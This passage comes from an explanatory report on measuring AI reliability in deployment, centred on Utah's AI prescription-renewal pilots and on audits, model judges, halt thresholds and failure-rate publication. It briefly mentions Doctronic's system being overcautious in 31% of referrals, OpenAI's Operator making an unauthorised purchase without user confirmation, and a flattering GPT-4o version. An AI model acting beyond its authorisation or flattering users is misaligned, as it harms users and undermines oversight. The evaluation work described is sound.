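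In the first stage in Utah, physicians judge the system's proposal without having to reach their own decision first, so it is not a true parallel run. Without that step, it is easier for them to accept a plausible mistake, as doctors did in the trial on skin conditions. A second physician who sees the same proposal may make the same error.

Doctronic's rate of agreement with physicians in its first five months depends on how the company counts agreement. According to Fierce Healthcare, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The better-known figure of 97% also counts cases in which the first physician wanted more information but a second considered the renewal appropriate. The second physician reviewed only cases the first had doubts about, so this step could only raise the agreement rate.

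TechTarget reported that the physicians also based their judgment on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physicians wouldn't know about it either. The American College of Physicians has warned that a renewal can depend on recent symptoms, laboratory results and other illnesses, and that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. A parallel run in which physicians interviewed the patients themselves would test the AI's questions as well as its decisions.

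When Doctronic's system referred a clinical case to a physician and didn't recommend renewal, the physician considered the referral overcautious 31% of the time. The state welcomes overcaution in a new system. An unnecessary referral takes some of a patient's time, whereas a wrong renewal could cause an injury, so it makes sense to count the two errors separately.

### What 100 clean cases can show

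Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

| Cases in a row without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
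|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If Nolla's first 100 prescriptions are all sound, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, or one in 33, at 95% confidence. A system with a 1% failure rate would have a 37% chance of making no errors in 100 cases. If physicians find one bad prescription among the 100, the upper limit rises to about 4.7%.

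The requirement for 95% agreement has the same problem with small samples. A system with a true agreement rate of 93% would reach 95% in about 29% of samples of 100 cases, but in only about 4% of samples of 500. Utah therefore has good reason to ask for hundreds of cases.

The 3/n rule also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only 80%, the upper limit on the failure rate after 100 cases with no detected failures rises from 3% to 3.75%. The cases must also be independent and resemble future ones. For example, a system that misjudges badly lit photographs may fail every week for a patient whose home is poorly lit, so ten photographs from one person are much weaker evidence than one each from ten people.

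Finally, the system has to stay the same. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found it overcautious. This is a sensible use of the results, but a clean record from before the change is only indirect evidence about the changed system. A company that updates its model every month may never collect 30,000 cases on one version.

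### When no test is long enough

Some products need to be so reliable that nobody could test them for long enough. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the classic argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a program has run for t hours without failing, and the testers began with no reason to think one failure rate more likely than another. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is then

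t ÷ (t + s).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. To have an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure, roughly the scale of aviation's target for catastrophic failures, it would need a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good development methods, backup systems and mathematical proofs. They concluded that it could strengthen the case that a program is reliable but couldn't make up so large a difference.

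Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years. To estimate the cars' actual fatality rate to within 20%, the company would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

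An acne service doesn't need to be as safe as aviation. But even showing that it fails no more than once in 10,000 cases takes 30,000 cases without a failure. That is 60 times as many as the second stage provides if each of its 500 patients gets one prescription.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to learn about rare failures from fewer cases. The method gives each test query an elicitation probability, the chance that the query makes the model behave in a particular unwanted way. For a specific harmful answer, testers can calculate this from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, even if the model never gives that answer during the test. They then record how the highest probability in the set rises as they add queries. In the experiments, log(−log p), where p is the highest probability, fell in nearly a straight line against the logarithm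 of the number of queries, so testers could extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −13.8 and −9.2, so a tenfold increase in queries brings the logarithm a third closer to zero. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million queries will have a logarithm of about −2.7, or a probability of roughly 6.5%. A model that looked safe in a small trial would then be quite likely to misbehave if enough people used it.

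The forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained. They depend on future queries resembling past ones, and testers must define the unwanted behaviour in advance. The method could therefore warn Nolla about a known danger, such as prescribing to a pregnant patient, but not about one that nobody had thought of. It also extrapolates from the most extreme cases in a sample, so one or two unusual queries can change the forecast a great deal.

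### Releasing to a few people first

A staged release limits how many people a fault can affect. Suppose an airline receives 10,000 requests a day, and a new agent makes a serious mistake in one of every 500. If the agent handles every request, it harms about 20 customers on the first day. If it handles only 1% of them, it harms about one customer every five days, and the staff have time to notice the problem.

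This step can reveal faults that depend on how real users behave, such as pasting in a whole email or changing their minds halfway through. If the airline assigns requests to the agent at random, it can also compare the agent's results with its staff's over the same days. A comparison with last month's results would be weaker, because a storm or a holiday could have changed what customers asked for.

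Rare faults take longer to appear in a small release. At 100 requests a day, a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 requests will appear about once every 100 days. Some faults also spread only later, as one of Anthropic's bugs did after a routine change in how the company distributed requests. A small trial can also reveal only what the company measures, as OpenAI found when users liked its flattering version of GPT-4o.

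The first 100 patients to sign up for Nolla may be younger or more comfortable with technology than later ones. Acne treatments also usually take weeks to work, so if 100 people enrol quickly, physicians could finish approving their prescriptions before anyone knows whether the treatment has helped. Nolla can collect that evidence later through its weekly check-ins, provided that patients whose skin hasn't improved keep answering.

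### Auditing a sample of live cases

Once nobody checks every decision, an audit can still find errors that no user has reported. Reviewers have to choose the cases at random, because staff who pick their own examples may choose the clear ones. If an audit covers a share f of the cases and the system has made m mistakes, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − f)^m.

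If the system writes one dangerous prescription, an audit of 10% of prescriptions, Utah's minimum, has a one in ten chance of including it. The system would have to make 22 mistakes before the audit had a 90% chance of including at least one. A monthly audit is therefore much better at measuring a common problem than at catching a rare one, and it may come weeks after the patient has used the medicine.

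Auditors can find more errors with the same effort if they concentrate on risky cases. Suppose 100 of Nolla's 1,000 prescriptions in a month go to patients whose acne is close to the severity limit. The auditors check all 100 and a random 50 of the other 900, and find five mistakes in the first group and one in the second. Each checked case in the second group represents 18 prescriptions, so the estimate is 5 + 18 = 23 mistakes, or 2.3%. If the auditors divided six mistakes by 150 checks, they would get 4%, which is much too high.

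### Using a model as the judge

People can't read thousands of conversations a day, so many companies have a language model look for failures, as Rabanser and colleagues did to score safety. The judge makes two kinds of error: it misses real failures and flags good cases. A company can measure both by having experts label a set of cases and comparing the judge's verdicts with theirs. It can then correct the share of cases that the judge flags:

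true failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate).

Suppose a judge flags 5% of cases, catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 3% of good cases. The true failure rate is (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%, and almost six in ten flagged cases are false alarms. A company that reported the uncorrected 5% would be reporting nearly twice its true failure rate.

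When failures are rare, the correction depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate is 2%, the true failure rate is 3.8%, but if it is 4%, the true failure rate is 1.3%. To measure a false alarm rate of 3% to within one percentage point, the company needs expert labels on about 1,100 good cases. It also needs to repeat the labelling when the system or its users change, because a judge may do worse on kinds of cases that the experts never labelled.

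The company can rely less on the formula by having people check some of the judge's work every month. Suppose the judge flags 500 of 10,000 cases. People read all 500 and confirm 208 failures. They also read a random 500 of the 9,500 cases that the judge passed, and find three more. That suggests about 57 failures among all 9,500 passed cases, so the total is about 265, or 2.65%. Because the estimate for the passed cases rests on only three failures, the true rate could plausibly be from 2.2% to 3.7%.

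A judge can't detect failures that leave no sign in the record, and it may share blind spots with the system it is grading, especially if both use the same model. The experts who label the cases can also miss the failures that the judge misses, which makes the measured catch rate too high.

### Deciding when to stop

Companies applying to Utah's programme can propose benchmarks for each phase, but the state's AI office and the agency that regulates the field must approve them. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* also requires a plan for returning to an earlier phase if results decline or patients come to harm. For pilots like Nolla's, a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event triggers an immediate pause. The company must report the incident to the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

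Stopping after one severe event makes sense because waiting for enough of them to calculate a rate would harm more people. Minor errors happen even when a system works as expected, so stopping for them requires a numerical threshold, which is harder to set than it seems.

Suppose a company accepts a 2% rate of minor errors, checks 50 random cases a week and halts the system if it finds four or more errors. While the error rate stays at 2%, the chance of a false alarm is about 1.8% in any one week, but about 61% over a year of weekly checks. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the company has a 75% chance of noticing in the first week. If it only doubles to 4%, the chance is 14% a week, so the system would run for about seven weeks on average before the company stopped it. Such small increases are hard to detect in a sample of 50. A larger sample, with the threshold raised to match, would reduce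 both false alarms and delays in detection.

Halting a system prevents further mistakes but doesn't reverse the ones it has made. A physician can cancel an unfilled prescription, but can't undo a patient's reaction to a cream. A company that halts a system also needs another way to do the work. Utah's physicians can resume full review of a few hundred patients, but an airline that has dismissed most of its call centre staff couldn't quickly replace an AI agent that handles 10,000 requests a day.

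### Incidents, complaints and silence

After a failure, investigators can reconstruct what happened, fix the step that allowed it and add the case to the tests for the next version. They can also learn from near misses, such as a bad prescription that a pharmacist refused to fill. Utah requires each company in its refill pilots to let pharmacists refer any AI-generated refill to one of the company's physicians.

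One incident is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which Operator, an OpenAI agent, made an unauthorised purchase without getting the required confirmation from the user. That was a good reason to check the safeguard, but it did not show how often the safeguard fails.

A count of incidents is an even weaker measure of reliability, because it depends on how hard people look. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy wrote in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had also rated the risk in each case where its system and a physician disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". But a physician still had to authorise every renewal at that point, so the lack of reported incidents was evidence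 about the AI and the physicians together, and only weak evidence of how the AI would perform without them.

Users report few of the problems they meet. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 3.89% contained any user feedback. Much of it was vague, such as the single word "wrong". The researchers interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers to good feedback, including that people often can't verify an answer. In a second experiment, 20 people gave more frequent and more useful feedback through an interface designed to address these barriers than through ChatGPT's. The experiment was small, and people who know researchers are watching may take more trouble over feedback than someone in a hurry at work.

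Low reporting rates make complaints hard to interpret. Suppose 3% of a system's answers are wrong, and users notice half of these errors and report one in ten of those they notice. The company receives complaints about 0.15% of answers. If an update makes the errors more convincing, so that users notice only a quarter of them, complaints will fall by half even though 3% of answers are still wrong.

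Complaints can reveal kinds of failure that no test covers. A company can estimate how common these failures are by asking a random sample of users whether the result was right, or by checking the outcome later. For example, an airline can look up whether a passenger had to call again. Nolla's weekly check-ins are a better source than waiting for complaints, but a patient whose skin has improved can't tell whether another cream would have worked faster.

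Privacy limits what outsiders can check. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, the company can give approved auditors the records of individual patients if it first removes anything that identifies them. This is much harder to do for a photograph of a face than for a list of symptoms, because the auditor needs to see the face clearly to judge the acne. Without names, auditors also can't easily find out whether a patient later saw another doctor about a side effect.

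### Should vendors have to publish their failure rates?

Doctronic's figures are a good reason to require publication. The company has publicly reported 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained from the state and that the broadcaster KUER published in October. From January to September, patients made 2,317 refill requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them.

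These figures are consistent, because a system can be right about most of its recommendations and still complete only about a quarter of requests. A patient deciding whether to use the service, or a state deciding whether to expand it, needs both figures. Even if none of those renewals caused harm, there were fewer than 600 of them, so a harm rate of 1 in 200 is still plausible.

Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations is similarly hard to use without more detail. Patients would need to know how many cases the figure covers, who chose them, and whether the clinicians had already seen the AI's answer. They would need to know what was wrong with the rest of the recommendations, because a cream that is slightly too weak matters much less than a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy.

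Compulsory publication could discourage companies from looking for failures, which is the best argument against it. A vendor that audits 10% of its cases will find more errors than one that audits 1%, and its published count will look worse. US aviation partly avoids this problem by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. Vendors of general-purpose models also often can't tell whether an answer was right, because only the customer knows what happened next. Even when they can tell, a vendor whose customers give it harder work will seem less reliable than its competitors. Detailed reports could also give attackers instructions. An outside test of Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately.

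Most of these objections apply to a bare count of failures or a single percentage. A vendor can publish the number of cases, how it chose the ones it checked and which version it tested, while leaving out details that would help an attacker. Regulators can counter the incentive to look less hard for failures by setting a minimum audit, as Utah does, and by verifying the results independently. Utah's office says it checks the key figures in companies' reports, and it publishes the agreements that specify what companies must report.

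A duty to publish failure rates would work best for narrow products like Nolla's, where physicians can largely agree on what counts as a bad prescription. For a general chatbot, a single failure rate would average failures on recipes with failures on legal advice, and a vendor could lower that rate simply by attracting more people who want recipes.
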